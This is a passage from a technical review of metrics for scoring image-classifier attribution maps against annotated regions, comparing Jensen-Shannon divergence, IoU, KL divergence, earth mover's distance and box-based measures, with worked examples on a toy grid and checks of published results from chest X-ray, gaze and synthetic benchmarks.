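| ADJACENT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 1 |
| DISTANT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 1 |
| SINGLE-PIXEL | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.829 | 0.574 | 0.910 |
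| UNIFORM | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.664 | 0.460 | 0.815 |

A lower JSD is better, so the uniform map ranks above SINGLE-PIXEL even though a uniform map carries no information about the object. The uniform map also ranks higher on IoU.

JSD and IoU can rank highlights differently. A highlight of five pixels inside the annotated square has an IoU of 0.313 and a JSD of 0.480, while HALF-OVERLAPPING has a better IoU (0.333) but a worse JSD (0.5). JSD penalises the mismatch somewhat less than IoU when one region lies inside the other, which may be an advantage for explanations, but the difference is modest and unrelated to distance.

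The informativeness criterion seems odd because it depends on which end of the scale represents a total miss. JSD meets it because a total miss scores 1, and IoU fails it because a total miss scores 0. Reporting 1 − JSD and 1 − IoU instead would reverse both results without adding information to either measure.

### Checking the printed values

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar report precision and recall beside every JSD, so readers can apply the formula to their examples. They describe scores from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, but their values for the overlapping explanations are consistent with natural logarithms, so the last column below gives the formula's result multiplied by ln 2.

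| Example | Precision | Recall | IoU | Printed JSD | JSD from the formula, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.781 | 0.576 | 0.496 | 0.23 | 0.231 |
| b | 0.341 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.56 | 0.560 |
| c | 0.155 | 0.185 | 0.092 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| d | 0.278 | 1 | 0.278 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| e | 0.139 | 1 | 0.139 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| f | 0.069 | 1 | 0.069 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| g | 0.792 | 0.068 | 0.066 | 0.575 | 0.574 |
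| h | 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.616 | 0.615 |
| i | 1 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.674 | 0.646 |

Eight of the nine JSD values match to within the rounding of precision and recall. The ninth, for example i, should be about 0.646 rather than 0.674. That example's precision, recall, IoU and mean absolute error agree with one another, so the JSD is the inconsistent value. With perfect precision, a JSD of 0.674 nats would require a recall of about 0.006, a third of the printed recall.

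The printed values for the three disjoint examples, 0.693, 0.734 and 0.806, are a bigger problem. They can't all be right, because disjoint masks always have the same JSD in a given base. In natural logarithms that value is 0.693, which is also the maximum, so the second and third values are too high. In base 2 it is exactly 1, which matches none of them.

Rounding and the added constant can't account for the excess either. If a few pixels did overlap but the overlap was rounded to zero in print, the JSD would be below the maximum. The constant ε also lowers the JSD. For two uniform, disjoint regions of n pixels each, it changes the ratio inside the logarithm from 2 to 2(1 + nε)/(1 + 2nε), which is always smaller than 2. With ε = 10⁻⁶, JSD falls from 0.693 to 0.606 nats for regions of 100,000 pixels, but only to 0.692 for regions of 1,000 pixels. A poorly chosen constant can therefore make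 JSD depend on the size of the disjoint regions, but it can't raise the score above ln 2.

The values 0.734 and 0.806 therefore can't be JSDs of normalised maps, and they are the only printed evidence that JSD changes with the distance between regions that do not intersect. Without them, JSD fails the localisation criterion for the same reason as IoU.

The overlapping examples give little reason to prefer JSD either. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar arrange them in three rows of three, each running from more to less desirable, and IoU gives the same order as JSD within each row. Across all nine examples, the two metrics differ only in that JSD ranks c below f and g. The examples do support their criticism of precision and recall, since recall is 1 for d, e and f, and precision ranks g, h and i in reverse order.

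JSD also does not fully meet the multi-target criterion, which requires a score to treat each region independently. Suppose an X-ray has two boxed findings, one of 900 pixels and one of 100. A highlight that covers exactly the large one has a JSD of 0.05 bits, which is nearly perfect, while a highlight that covers exactly the small one has a JSD of 0.76 bits, even though each covers one of the two findings. Treating the regions independently would require computing a score for each region and then averaging.

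### The ranking of segmentation algorithms

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar used JSD to decide how LIME should divide an X-ray into superpixels. They compared three algorithms. SLIC clusters pixels by colour and position into patches of similar size, Felzenszwalb merges pixels along a graph, and Quickshift, LIME's default, groups pixels around peaks of density in colour and position. They ran each with its default settings and with settings they had tuned, starting from a search on 50 VinDr-CXR images. The table shows the JSD for each of the classifier's three most probable classes, averaged over a random sample of 2,000 VinDr-CXR images and over explanations of one, two and four superpixels.

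| Segmentation | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC, tuned | 0.558 | 0.562 | 0.603 |
| SLIC, default | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.612 |
| Felzenszwalb, tuned | 0.559 | 0.565 | 0.607 |
| Felzenszwalb, default | 0.565 | 0.568 | 0.608 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.607 | 0.615 | 0.624 |
| Quickshift, default | 0.619 | 0.629 | 0.635 |

They conclude that tuned SLIC is best. Its lead over tuned Felzenszwalb is between 0.001 and 0.004, which is too small to mean much without a measure of spread. The gap to Quickshift, about 0.05 for the first two classes, is more convincing. They also connect the scores to the classifier's confidence, since explanations get worse from the first class to the third. (Their text describes this as a decrease in JSD, but the printed averages increase.)

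If these averages are in nats, like the nine overlapping examples, they lie between 81 and 92 per cent of the maximum. An explanation with equal precision and recall would have a JSD of 0.558 at an IoU of only 0.11, and 0.635 at an IoU of 0.04. The average would also be near 0.558 if about four-fifths of the explanations missed their boxes entirely and the rest fit perfectly. Reporting the share of disjoint cases beside the average would distinguish these two kinds of failure and show how often the supposed advantage of JSD could have applied.

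Averages around 0.6 are also hard to judge without a baseline score for highlighting the whole of each image in the same set of 2,000. In examples g, h and i, the printed values imply that the annotation covers about 5.6 per cent of the image. Highlighting the entire X-ray would then score 0.584 nats, better than the 0.616 of example h, whose highlight lies wholly inside the annotation. IoU also ranks the whole-image highlight above example h.

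Superpixel size further complicates the comparison. *MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) reports that SLIC and Felzenszwalb, with the same tuned settings, divide a VinDr-CXR image into 49 and 158 superpixels on average, so an average superpixel covers 2 per cent of the image under SLIC and 0.6 per cent under Felzenszwalb. If a box covers 4 per cent of the image, a single average superpixel wholly inside it scores 0.21 nats under SLIC and 0.46 under Felzenszwalb. This gap comes entirely from size and is three times the full range of the published averages. Size can't be the only influence, since the two algorithms scored almost the same, but the ranking doesn't separate how closely the superpixels match the boxes in size from how well LIME chose among them.

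### Graded maps and graded annotations

JSD is still useful because it gives one bounded number that penalises both attribution outside the object and parts of the object left out. IoU does the same, but standard IoU needs a threshold, whereas JSD can use the original attribution values. The 2024 study lost this advantage by converting the explanations into masks.

For a graded map p and an annotated region with the even value q = 1/|A|, the formula becomes

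JSD = 1 − ½ Σ_{i∈A} (p_i + q) · h(p_i / (p_i + q)) bits.

The sum runs only over the annotated region, so JSD depends on how much attribution falls inside the region and how evenly it is spread there, but not on where the rest falls. If 5% of the attribution is spread evenly over the object, JSD is 0.855, whether the other 95% surrounds the object or is in the opposite corner.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that shuffling the pixels of the map and the annotation in the same way doesn't change JSD, because JSD is a sum of terms that each involve one pixel. One such shuffle swaps the pixels of ADJACENT with those of DISTANT and leaves the annotated square in place, which turns one map into the other. Any metric unchanged by such a shuffle, including IoU, mass share and ROC area, must therefore give both maps the same score. Measuring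 distance requires a metric that uses the positions of pixels.

Why, then, might JSD seem to measure distance? With two smooth distributions it often does. *A note on the f-divergences between multivariate location-scale families* (2022) shows that for two Gaussians of the same shape, JSD rises strictly with the distance between their centres. Gaussians have tails that never quite reach zero, so they always overlap a little. For two round Gaussians, the values are approximately:

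| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD, bits | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

JSD clearly separates a shift of one standard deviation between two Gaussian blobs from a shift of two, but it barely changes beyond six. If both blobs have a standard deviation of 20 pixels, a miss by 120 pixels and a miss by 500 get practically the same score. A box has no tails, so when the annotation is a box, JSD is sensitive to distance only if some of the map's attribution falls inside it.

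Graded annotations are a better use for JSD. Instead of merging the three radiologists' boxes for a VinDr-CXR image into one region, a researcher can count how many radiologists marked each pixel. Suppose that on the example grid two radiologists mark the usual square in columns 1–4 and the third marks columns 2–5. After normalisation, the values are highest in the columns all three marked and low but positive in column 5. HALF-OVERLAPPING improves from 0.5 to 0.365 bits, and DISTANT stays at 1. ADJACENT improves from 1 to 0.865, but only because its first column lies inside the third radiologist's box. A highlight that starts one column farther right would still score 1.

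### Uses since 2024

In their 2025 paper, Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar again recommend JSD for regions with little or no overlap. Their method, MindfulLIME, replaces LIME's random samples with a fixed search through neighbouring superpixels, so that repeated runs give the same explanation. They compared it with LIME on 200 X-rays, using 1 − JSD with base-2 logarithms as a "localization precision score". For binary masks this score equals ((P + R)/2) · h(P/(P + R)), which is 0 for every disjoint pair, so it fails their own 2024 criterion that a metric should never be zero.

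MindfulLIME beat LIME on this score in every setting tested. This is evidence of better overlap, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the method reduces the distance between explanations and annotations. Both methods also scored higher with four superpixels than with one, which area may partly explain. If a box is the size of four superpixels, one superpixel inside it scores 0.45, while four superpixels score 0.5 even when two of them fall outside the box.

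Other recent work on chest X-rays has used different metrics. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) scores LIME, Grad-CAM and the game-theoretic method SHAP on 921 X-rays with VinDr-CXR boxes. It reports the proportion of box pixels that fall within the top few per cent of each map, which is pixel recall at a fixed highlight size. *LEMON* (2026) compares its explanations with ellipses drawn by radiologists and reports several metrics, including average precision over pixels, the area under the curve of IoU against the threshold, and separate scores for coverage and precision. The separate scores show whether a map misses part of the marked region or highlights pixels outside it, which a single JSD value can't show.

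JSD is used more often to compare two attribution maps, neither of which is the correct answer. *Exploring Complementarity and Explainability in CNNs for Periocular Verification Across Acquisition Distances* (2025) uses it to compare the LIME heatmaps of three networks that recognise people from the area around the eye. The heatmaps that differed least were often for pictures with glasses, which the networks had apparently learned to ignore. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) uses it to select the images on which two models' maps differ most, for people to inspect. JSD's insensitivity to distance matters less in these comparisons because the aim is to find disagreement of any kind.

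Stefani and colleagues compared attribution maps with records of where people looked, which are graded maps to begin with. They tested a convolutional network, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, a network that scans an image as a sequence of patches, on photographs of birds, chest X-rays and faces. The reference for the X-rays came from one radiologist, whose gaze an eye tracker recorded over 1,083 images. They report three scores. One is 1 − JSD in bits. The second is a chi-square similarity,

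1 − Σ_i (p_i − q_i)² / (p_i + q_i),

and the third is the correlation between the two maps across all pixels.

On the X-rays, Vision Mamba's maps had an average JSD similarity of 0.8214, a chi-square similarity of 0.8742 and a correlation of −0.0108. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that the maps cover the right region but that attribution strength within it is unrelated to the radiologist's gaze. They reasonably add that reporting JSD alone would have hidden the mismatch.

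The first two numbers don't fit together. The inequality h(x) ≥ 4x(1 − x) implies that, for any pair of maps,

JSD similarity ≥ (1 + chi-square similarity)/2,

and this holds for averages too. A chi-square similarity of 0.8742 therefore requires a JSD similarity of at least 0.937, so the two printed averages can't both follow the stated definitions.

The interpretation is doubtful as well. If two maps have unrelated random values between 0 and 1 in the same 16 per cent of a large image and zeros elsewhere, their correlation is about 0.72, because both are positive in that region and zero outside it. An average correlation near zero is more likely with maps spread over most of the X-ray than with maps that agree on a limited region.

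Spread-out maps can reach a high JSD similarity even when they are unrelated. Two maps that fill a large image with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected similarity of 0.85 and an expected correlation of 0. A study that uses JSD on graded maps should therefore also score a reference unrelated to the image, such as the gaze recorded for a different patient.

*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026), the most recent comparison of these metrics, doesn't include a divergence. It sorts metrics into five families, based on overlap, the peak, mass, leakage outside the annotation, and distance, and applies one metric from each family to two synthetic and two medical datasets. It leaves leakage out of the rankings because leakage is exactly 1 minus mass share, the same kind of duplication as error and accuracy in the 2024 study. Its distance metric is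 the Hausdorff distance, which depends on how far apart the pixels of the two regions are.

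## Measures that grow with distance

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) can't measure how far a highlight is from the object, because shuffling the pixels of the map and the annotation in the same way doesn't change it. The same is true of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and correlation, although Stefani and colleagues describe correlation as a measure of spatial structure. Correlation measures whether high values coincide pixel by pixel, so a highlight that narrowly misses a small object gets about the same value as one on the far side of the image.

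Blurring both inputs before scoring brings pixel positions in indirectly, while earth mover's distance (EMD) uses the distances between pixels themselves.

### Blurring the map and the annotation

Blurring spreads each pixel's value over its neighbours, so regions that share no pixel get tails that overlap. The simplest case is two round Gaussian blobs with the same standard deviation σ and centres a and b, a distance d apart. At a point x, the logarithm of the ratio of the first blob to the second is (|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / 2σ². For points drawn from the first blob, |x − a|² averages 2σ² and |x − b|² averages 2σ² + d². The KL divergence is therefore

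KL = d² / 2σ².

The table compares this with four other scores. Similarity, a common score in gaze research, is Σ min(p_i, q_i), the mass the two normalised maps share. The correlations are for a very large image.

| Distance between centres, in σ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, nats | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 32 |
| JSD, bits | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Similarity | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
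| Correlation | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EMD, in σ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

JSD, similarity and correlation barely change once a miss exceeds about four standard deviations. KL keeps growing, but as the square of the distance, so one miss by 8σ adds as much to an average as 64 misses by 1σ.

KL's growth also depends on tiny values far from the blob's centre, which software may not preserve. The MIT Saliency Benchmark, a public ranking of models that predict where people look, adds a constant of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to avoid dividing by zero. If σ is 35 pixels, the blob falls below this constant about 260 pixels from its centre, and the penalty hardly grows beyond that. An 8-bit image file rounds the blob to zero at only about 120 pixels.

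The width of the blur determines how far a map can miss and still score. If a researcher blurs only the annotation, a correctly placed map can lose points for having the wrong width. Two blobs with the same centre, one twice as wide as the other, have a similarity of 0.53, the same as two blobs of equal width whose centres are 1.26σ apart. The score therefore can't distinguish a misplaced map from one that is too broad. Blurring both inputs equally reduces this problem, because a sharp map that matches a sharp mask still matches it afterwards.

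In *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention*, Gide, Dodge and Karam (2016) tried several blur widths for each model's maps and kept the width that scored best. This gives a best-case result, which is also the drawback of picking the best cut-off for IoU.

### What comparisons with gaze show

Gaze researchers have long compared graded maps. They record fixations, the points where a person's eyes rest, and place a Gaussian on each one. For the benchmark analysed in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, 39 people looked at each of 300 photographs for two seconds. The Gaussians have a standard deviation of 35 pixels, or one degree of visual angle, to allow for the size of the area seen sharply and for eye-tracker error.

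The study scored several simple maps against the recorded gaze. The table shows four of the study's eight metrics. Higher is better for similarity and correlation, and lower is better for KL and EMD. EMD is the average distance that mass must travel to turn one map into the other.

| Map | Similarity | Correlation | KL | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze of one observer | 0.38 | 0.53 | 6.19 | 3.48 |
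| Blob in the centre | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 3.72 |
| Gaze from another photograph | 0.34 | 0.20 | 6.12 | 4.59 |
| Uniform map | 0.33 | 0.00 | 2.09 | 6.35 |

KL ranks a real observer's gaze map below a uniform map. One person looks at only a few places in two seconds, so their map is close to zero in many places where the others looked, and KL penalises those places heavily. Correlation and EMD rank the real observer first, but under EMD the lead over the central blob is small because the centre is never very far from any part of the image.

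A second test measures how heavily each metric penalises missed pixels. The researchers set a random quarter, half or three-quarters of the recorded gaze map's above-average pixels to zero, and expressed the loss in score as a percentage of the gap between a perfect score and the uniform map's. The losses were 2, 3 and 17 per cent for EMD; 15, 30 and 50 for correlation; 33, 61 and 82 for similarity; and 122, 270 and 391 for KL. EMD loses little because mass from neighbouring pixels has to move only a short distance to fill small gaps. It would lose far more if all the missing pixels came from one distant object.

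EMD was the only one of the eight metrics whose penalty grew with distance, yet it ranked gaze models much as several of the others did. Rank correlations among EMD, similarity, correlation and two other metrics were between 0.76 and 0.98. The study suggests that the models' mistakes were mostly complete misses rather than slightly misplaced highlights, and that EMD has the same centre bias as the other metrics. If attribution methods fail in the same way, a distance measure may seldom change which method ranks first.

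#### Shuffled scores

Gide and colleagues designed their shuffled Jensen-Shannon distance to remove this bias towards the centre. It compares two histograms of one map's values, rather than two maps pixel by pixel. The first histogram uses the values at points where people looked in the photograph, and the second uses the values at points where people looked in other photographs. The score is the square root of the JSD between the two histograms, and higher is better. A central blob scores poorly because people look near the centre of most photographs, so its values are high at both sets of points.

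The score does not account for how far a highlight is from the nearest fixation. The same paper's shuffled earth mover's distance doesn't either, because it moves mass between histogram bins and so measures differences in brightness rather than distance in pixels.

The shuffled Jensen-Shannon distance also fails to distinguish a map from its negative, in which bright and dark are reversed. Gide and colleagues criticise an earlier KL score for the same flaw and correct it by giving the score a minus sign when the map is higher at the borrowed points. Their Jensen-Shannon formula has no such sign. Reversing a map reverses the order of the bins in both histograms, which leaves JSD unchanged.

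#### Attribution maps and gaze in 2026

The table gives test results from the October 2026 comparison by Stefani and colleagues. Each cell lists the average JSD similarity (1 − JSD), followed by the average correlation with gaze.

| Network and attribution method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
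| Vision transformer, relevance propagation | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| The same transformer, mostly frozen in training | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.65 / −0.04 | 0.44 / 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, relevance propagation | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

Similarity and correlation rank the networks in almost the same order on birds and faces, but not on X-rays. There, freezing most of the transformer's weights raised its similarity from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered its correlation from 0.16 to −0.04 and its accuracy from 81 to 74 per cent. Vision Mamba has the highest similarity on X-rays and the lowest accuracy of the individual networks, at 64 per cent.

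Stefani and colleagues suggest that freezing may give more meaningful explanations of medical images, but the correlations give this little support. Unrelated maps can have a high JSD similarity if they are spread out, so the gain may only mean that freezing spread the attribution out. All the study's scores work pixel by pixel, so they can't show whether Vision Mamba's attribution lies a centimetre from where the radiologist looked or in the other lung.

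### Earth mover's distance

EMD treats the map as piles of earth and the annotation as holes of the same total volume. Let p_i and q_j be the normalised map and annotation, d_ij the distance between pixels i and j, and f_ij the mass that moves from i to j. Then

EMD(p, q) = min Σ_ij f_ij d_ij,

where the minimum runs over all plans with

f_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j f_ij = p_i and Σ_i f_ij = q_j.

The first equation ensures that every pile is emptied, and the second that every hole is filled. Since the total mass is 1, the result is the average distance the mass moves, in pixels. Some researchers divide this distance by the largest distance between any two pixels and subtract the quotient from 1, so that higher is better. On the 10 by 10 example grid, the largest distance is 12.73.

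| Map | EMD, pixels | 1 − EMD/12.73 |
|---|---|---|
| HALF-OVERLAPPING | 2 | 0.84 |
| ADJACENT | 4 | 0.69 |
| DISTANT | 8.49 | 0.33 |
| SINGLE-PIXEL | 1.59 | 0.88 |
| UNIFORM | about 4.6 | 0.64 |

EMD is the first of these measures to separate ADJACENT from DISTANT. It also ranks SINGLE-PIXEL above HALF-OVERLAPPING, whereas IoU ranks them the other way round. SINGLE-PIXEL has an EMD of 1.59 pixels because its mass must spread out to fill the annotated square.

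The normalised score is easy to misread. DISTANT, which lies in the corner opposite the object, still gets 0.33, and a uniform map gets 0.64. A map scores zero only if all its attribution is on one corner pixel and the whole annotation is on the opposite one. A score such as 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of a uniform map and a central blob as baselines.

EMD can also give a better score to a highlight that lies on no object. Suppose the grid has two annotated squares, in columns 1–4 and columns 7–10 of rows 1–4. If a map exactly covers the left square, half its mass must move six columns to the right, so its EMD is 3. A map that fills only the two empty columns between the squares has a lower EMD of 2.5. The gaze study found the same behaviour and called it hedging. On an X-ray with one finding in each lung, a highlight on the spine might score better than one that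 exactly covers a finding.

#### Faint background attribution

Faint background attribution can raise the EMD substantially because there are usually so many background pixels. If each of the 16 pixels in the annotated square has the value 1 and each of the 84 others has the value 0.1, the ROC area is still 1, but the EMD is about 1.9, almost as bad as HALF-OVERLAPPING's. In a 224 by 224 image with a 30 by 30 object, background pixels with one-hundredth of the object pixels' value hold 35 per cent of the total attribution.

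Capping the distance limits how much faraway errors can inflate EMD. Some EMD software, including the version Gide and colleagues used, counts every distance above a chosen limit as equal to that limit. With a cap of 4 pixels, ADJACENT has an EMD of 3 and DISTANT an EMD of 4. If every move counts as 1, EMD becomes 1 minus similarity and no longer depends on distance.

The Hausdorff distance, which researchers also apply to attributions, is the largest distance from a pixel in either region to the nearest pixel in the other. Unlike EMD, it doesn't weight a stray pixel by the attribution it carries. A map that covers the annotated square perfectly and evenly, but also includes one stray pixel in the far corner, has a Hausdorff distance of 8.49, the same as DISTANT's, and an EMD of only 0.63.

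#### Computing cost

The transport problem has one variable for each pairing of a map pixel with an annotated pixel. A 64 by 64 map and a 256-pixel object give about a million pairs, and a 224 by 224 map with a 30 by 30 object gives about 45 million. The gaze study therefore shrank both maps to 1/32 of their size before computing EMD, and still found it the slowest of its eight metrics.

Shrinking a map to a coarser grid discards distances shorter than a cell, but that may not matter if the map was already coarse. A 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells, so a researcher can average the mask down to the same grid and solve a very small problem.

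### EMD in benchmarks for false positives

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used EMD to test whether attribution methods highlight pixels that have nothing to do with the class. Their images are 64 pixels wide and show T-shaped or L-shaped blocks from the game Tetris on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
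- The multiplicative task uses the same positions but multiplies the shape into the background instead of adding it.
- In the rigid task, the shape appears at a random position and rotation.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether both are brighter or darker than the background, or one of each.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on up to three types of classifier, using only correctly classified images.

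The smoothed noise creates suppressor variables. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus noise, s + d, and a neighbour contains only the noise, d. A classifier can recover the signal by subtracting the second pixel from the first, so it gives them weights of 1 and −1. The second pixel alone carries no information about the class, but a map of the weights makes it look as important as the first. Clark and colleagues define an important pixel as one with a statistical link to the class, so they count attribution on pixels like the second as false. But the classifier does use the second pixel, so a map with a lower score may still describe the classifier accurately.

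They report the normalised EMD score. No attribution method was best throughout. Most scored lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise, and scores sometimes differed widely between classifiers with similar accuracy. A Laplace filter, which marks edges in the image without using the classifier, beat nearly all the attribution methods on smoothed backgrounds in the rigid and XOR tasks.

EMD penalises maps that highlight only an outline very lightly, which probably helps edge filters. On the example grid, a map of only the 12 border pixels of the annotated square has an EMD of 0.28 pixels and a normalised score of 0.98. EMD also penalises attribution to suppressors lightly, because they lie near the target. Clark and colleagues smoothed the noise with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, so the pixels that best predict the noise on a shape are close to it. The largest distance in a 64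 by 64 image is 89 pixels, so moving an otherwise perfect map 10 pixels off target lowers the normalised score by only 0.11.

#### An error that ignores missed pixels

When a classifier needs only part of a shape, EMD still penalises a correct map for not covering the rest. The penalty can be large in the linear task, because Clark and colleagues count both the T position and the L position as important in every image, since the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other. If the positions are 45 pixels apart, half the mass of a map that covers only the visible shape must move that distance, which lowers the map's score to about 0.75.

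They therefore added importance mass accuracy, which is mass share under another name and doesn't penalise missed pixels. The drop from independent to smoothed noise was clearest on this measure, in the rigid task, which fits with EMD's leniency towards nearby errors. In *EXACT*, a platform where developers submit attribution code for automatic scoring, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) call the difficulty the "subset problem" and report both measures for the same reason.

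Mass share solves the subset problem but does not account for distance. A small change to EMD would do both. Without the condition that every annotated pixel must receive its full share, each unit of attribution can move to the nearest annotated pixel, so the result is the average distance of the attribution from the object. SINGLE-PIXEL scores 0, HALF-OVERLAPPING 0.75, ADJACENT 2.5 and DISTANT 6.46. This version also takes much less computation, since it needs only one distance per pixel and no optimisation.

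#### The 2025 results on brain scans

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method for removing suppressors from explanations. It starts from a local linear model, such as LIME's, and measures how strongly each pixel or patch of pixels varies with that model's output across similar training images. In the two-pixel example, the noise pixel gets zero because it doesn't vary with the recovered signal.

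They report EMD divided by the largest distance, without subtracting it from 1, so lower is better. Their second score, importance mass error, is 1 minus mass share. The 2023 benchmark uses the name EMD for the opposite scale, so readers have to check the direction of an EMD score.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the XOR and rigid tasks, although the edge filters matched or beat it in the rigid task with smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to minimise EMD on separate images with known shapes. PatternLocal had several settings to tune and some of the other methods had none, so part of its lead may come from being tuned on the same metric used to compare the methods.

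The evaluation also used 128 by 128 brain scans with three to five artificial lesions, where the classifier had to distinguish regular lesions from irregular ones. The table shows the average EMD converted back into pixels.

| Method | EMD, as a fraction of the largest distance | EMD, pixels | Importance mass error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 18 | 0.894 |
| Gradient map | 0.124 | 22 | 0.933 |
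| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 24 | 0.956 |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.137 | 25 | 0.950 |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 30 | 0.969 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 31 | 0.971 |

Integrated gradients would get a high score of about 0.90 on the 2023 benchmark's scale, even though nearly nine-tenths of its attribution is off the lesions (its mass share is only 0.106).

PatternLocal did worse than both edge filters. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that faint attribution spread over many patches inflated the errors of PatternLocal and LIME. When they kept only attribution above 0.9 of the scale, PatternLocal had the lowest EMD. They conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks, but on the brain scans this is true only after the cut-off. So the ranking again depends on a threshold, even though EMD itself doesn't need one.

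The number of lesions also complicates these EMD values. All the lesions in a scan are of the same kind, so one may be enough for the classifier. Suppose a scan has four equal lesions, three of them about 40 pixels from the fourth. A map that covers exactly the fourth lesion and nothing else has an EMD of about 30 pixels, the same as PatternLocal's average, although its importance mass error is 0.

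### Box measures from object detection

Developers of object detectors ran into the same failure while training their networks. If a predicted box misses the object completely, IoU is 0 and stays 0 when the box moves slightly, so it gives the network no direction in which to improve. Generalised IoU addresses this by adding a penalty for empty space. If C is the smallest upright box that contains both the predicted box H and the annotated box A, then

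generalised IoU = IoU − (|C| − |H ∪ A|) / |C|.

The value runs from 1 for identical boxes towards −1 for small boxes that are far apart.

A second approach replaces each box with a Gaussian that has the same centre and standard deviations of half the width and half the height. It then uses a version of EMD that averages squared distances, which has a simple formula for such Gaussians. For boxes with centres (x, y), widths w and heights h,

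W² = (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (w₁ − w₂)²/4 + (h₁ − h₂)²/4.

Developers usually convert W into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula exp(−W/c), where the constant c reflects the typical size of objects in the dataset.

This approach is aimed at very small objects, for which IoU changes abruptly. A diagonal shift of two pixels in each direction lowers the IoU of an 80 by 80 box to 0.91 but that of an 8 by 8 box to 0.39. W is 2.83 pixels in both cases. With boxes drawn around the highlights of the example maps, the measures give:

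| Map | IoU | Generalised IoU | Gaussian box distance W, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALF-OVERLAPPING | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2 |
| ADJACENT | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DISTANT | 0 | −0.68 | 8.49 |
| SINGLE-PIXEL | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 2.24 |

Both separate ADJACENT from DISTANT, but generalised IoU does not track distance consistently. Moving the square six columns to the right gives −0.2. Moving it four columns right and four rows down gives −0.5, even though its centre is slightly closer to the original position. The score is lower because the box enclosing two diagonal squares contains more empty space. When one box lies inside the other, generalised IoU equals ordinary IoU, wherever the smaller box is.

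Neither measure seems to have become common for attribution maps, and neither CLEVR-XAI nor XAI-TRIS reports them. Both would need a box around the highlight, which requires a cut-off and discards the highlight's shape, as in the original box test. W also ranks SINGLE-PIXEL slightly below HALF-OVERLAPPING because it penalises a box for being smaller than the object, which suits a detector better than an explanation.

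### When a near miss deserves credit

A highlight can fall just outside an object because the map is too coarse, as when the peak of an enlarged Grad-CAM grid narrowly misses a small object. Penalising the method heavily for such a miss would mostly measure its resolution.

Or the classifier may really be using the surroundings. Suppose it recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain runs close to the air that the radiologist has marked, so an accurate map of the classifier's reasoning would get a good EMD. The hospital would want to know about this error, because the classifier would fail on patients who have not yet been treated. Mass share is more useful here because it gives no credit for attribution on the drain outside the marked region.

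A researcher can distinguish these cases by changing the image, but not by comparing the map with the annotation. One test is to cover the area just outside the marked region and run the classifier again. If the class score falls sharply, the surroundings probably matter, although the cover itself may also disturb the classifier. If covering the surroundings leaves the score unchanged but covering the marked region lowers it, the map is more likely to be imprecise.

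When the tolerance is meant to allow for a coarse map, the size of a map cell is a natural limit for it, whether the tolerance is the width of a blur or the cap on an EMD. Beyond that limit, extra pixels of distance may mean little. On a chest X-ray, for example, a highlight 60 pixels from a nodule but in the same lung may be a more reasonable mistake than one 40 pixels away on the heart, yet EMD with straight-line distances gives the highlight on the heart a better score.

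## Grid pointing games and synthetic images

Covering part of an image may itself disturb the classifier, so researchers have also built test images, and sometimes test networks, for which they know in advance where the evidence for a class must lie. They then compare attributions with that location instead of an annotator's region. CLEVR-XAI does this with rendered scenes and XAI-TRIS with noisy block shapes. Other tests use grids of photographs, networks with some connections cut, or networks trained to follow a known rule.

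### Tiles instead of boxes

The grid pointing game comes from *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) and needs only image labels:

1. Choose photographs that the classifier recognises confidently, each from a different class.
2. Tile them into a grid of n by n photographs.
3. Compute the map for one of the classes.
4. Divide the positive attribution in that class's tile by the positive attribution in the whole grid.

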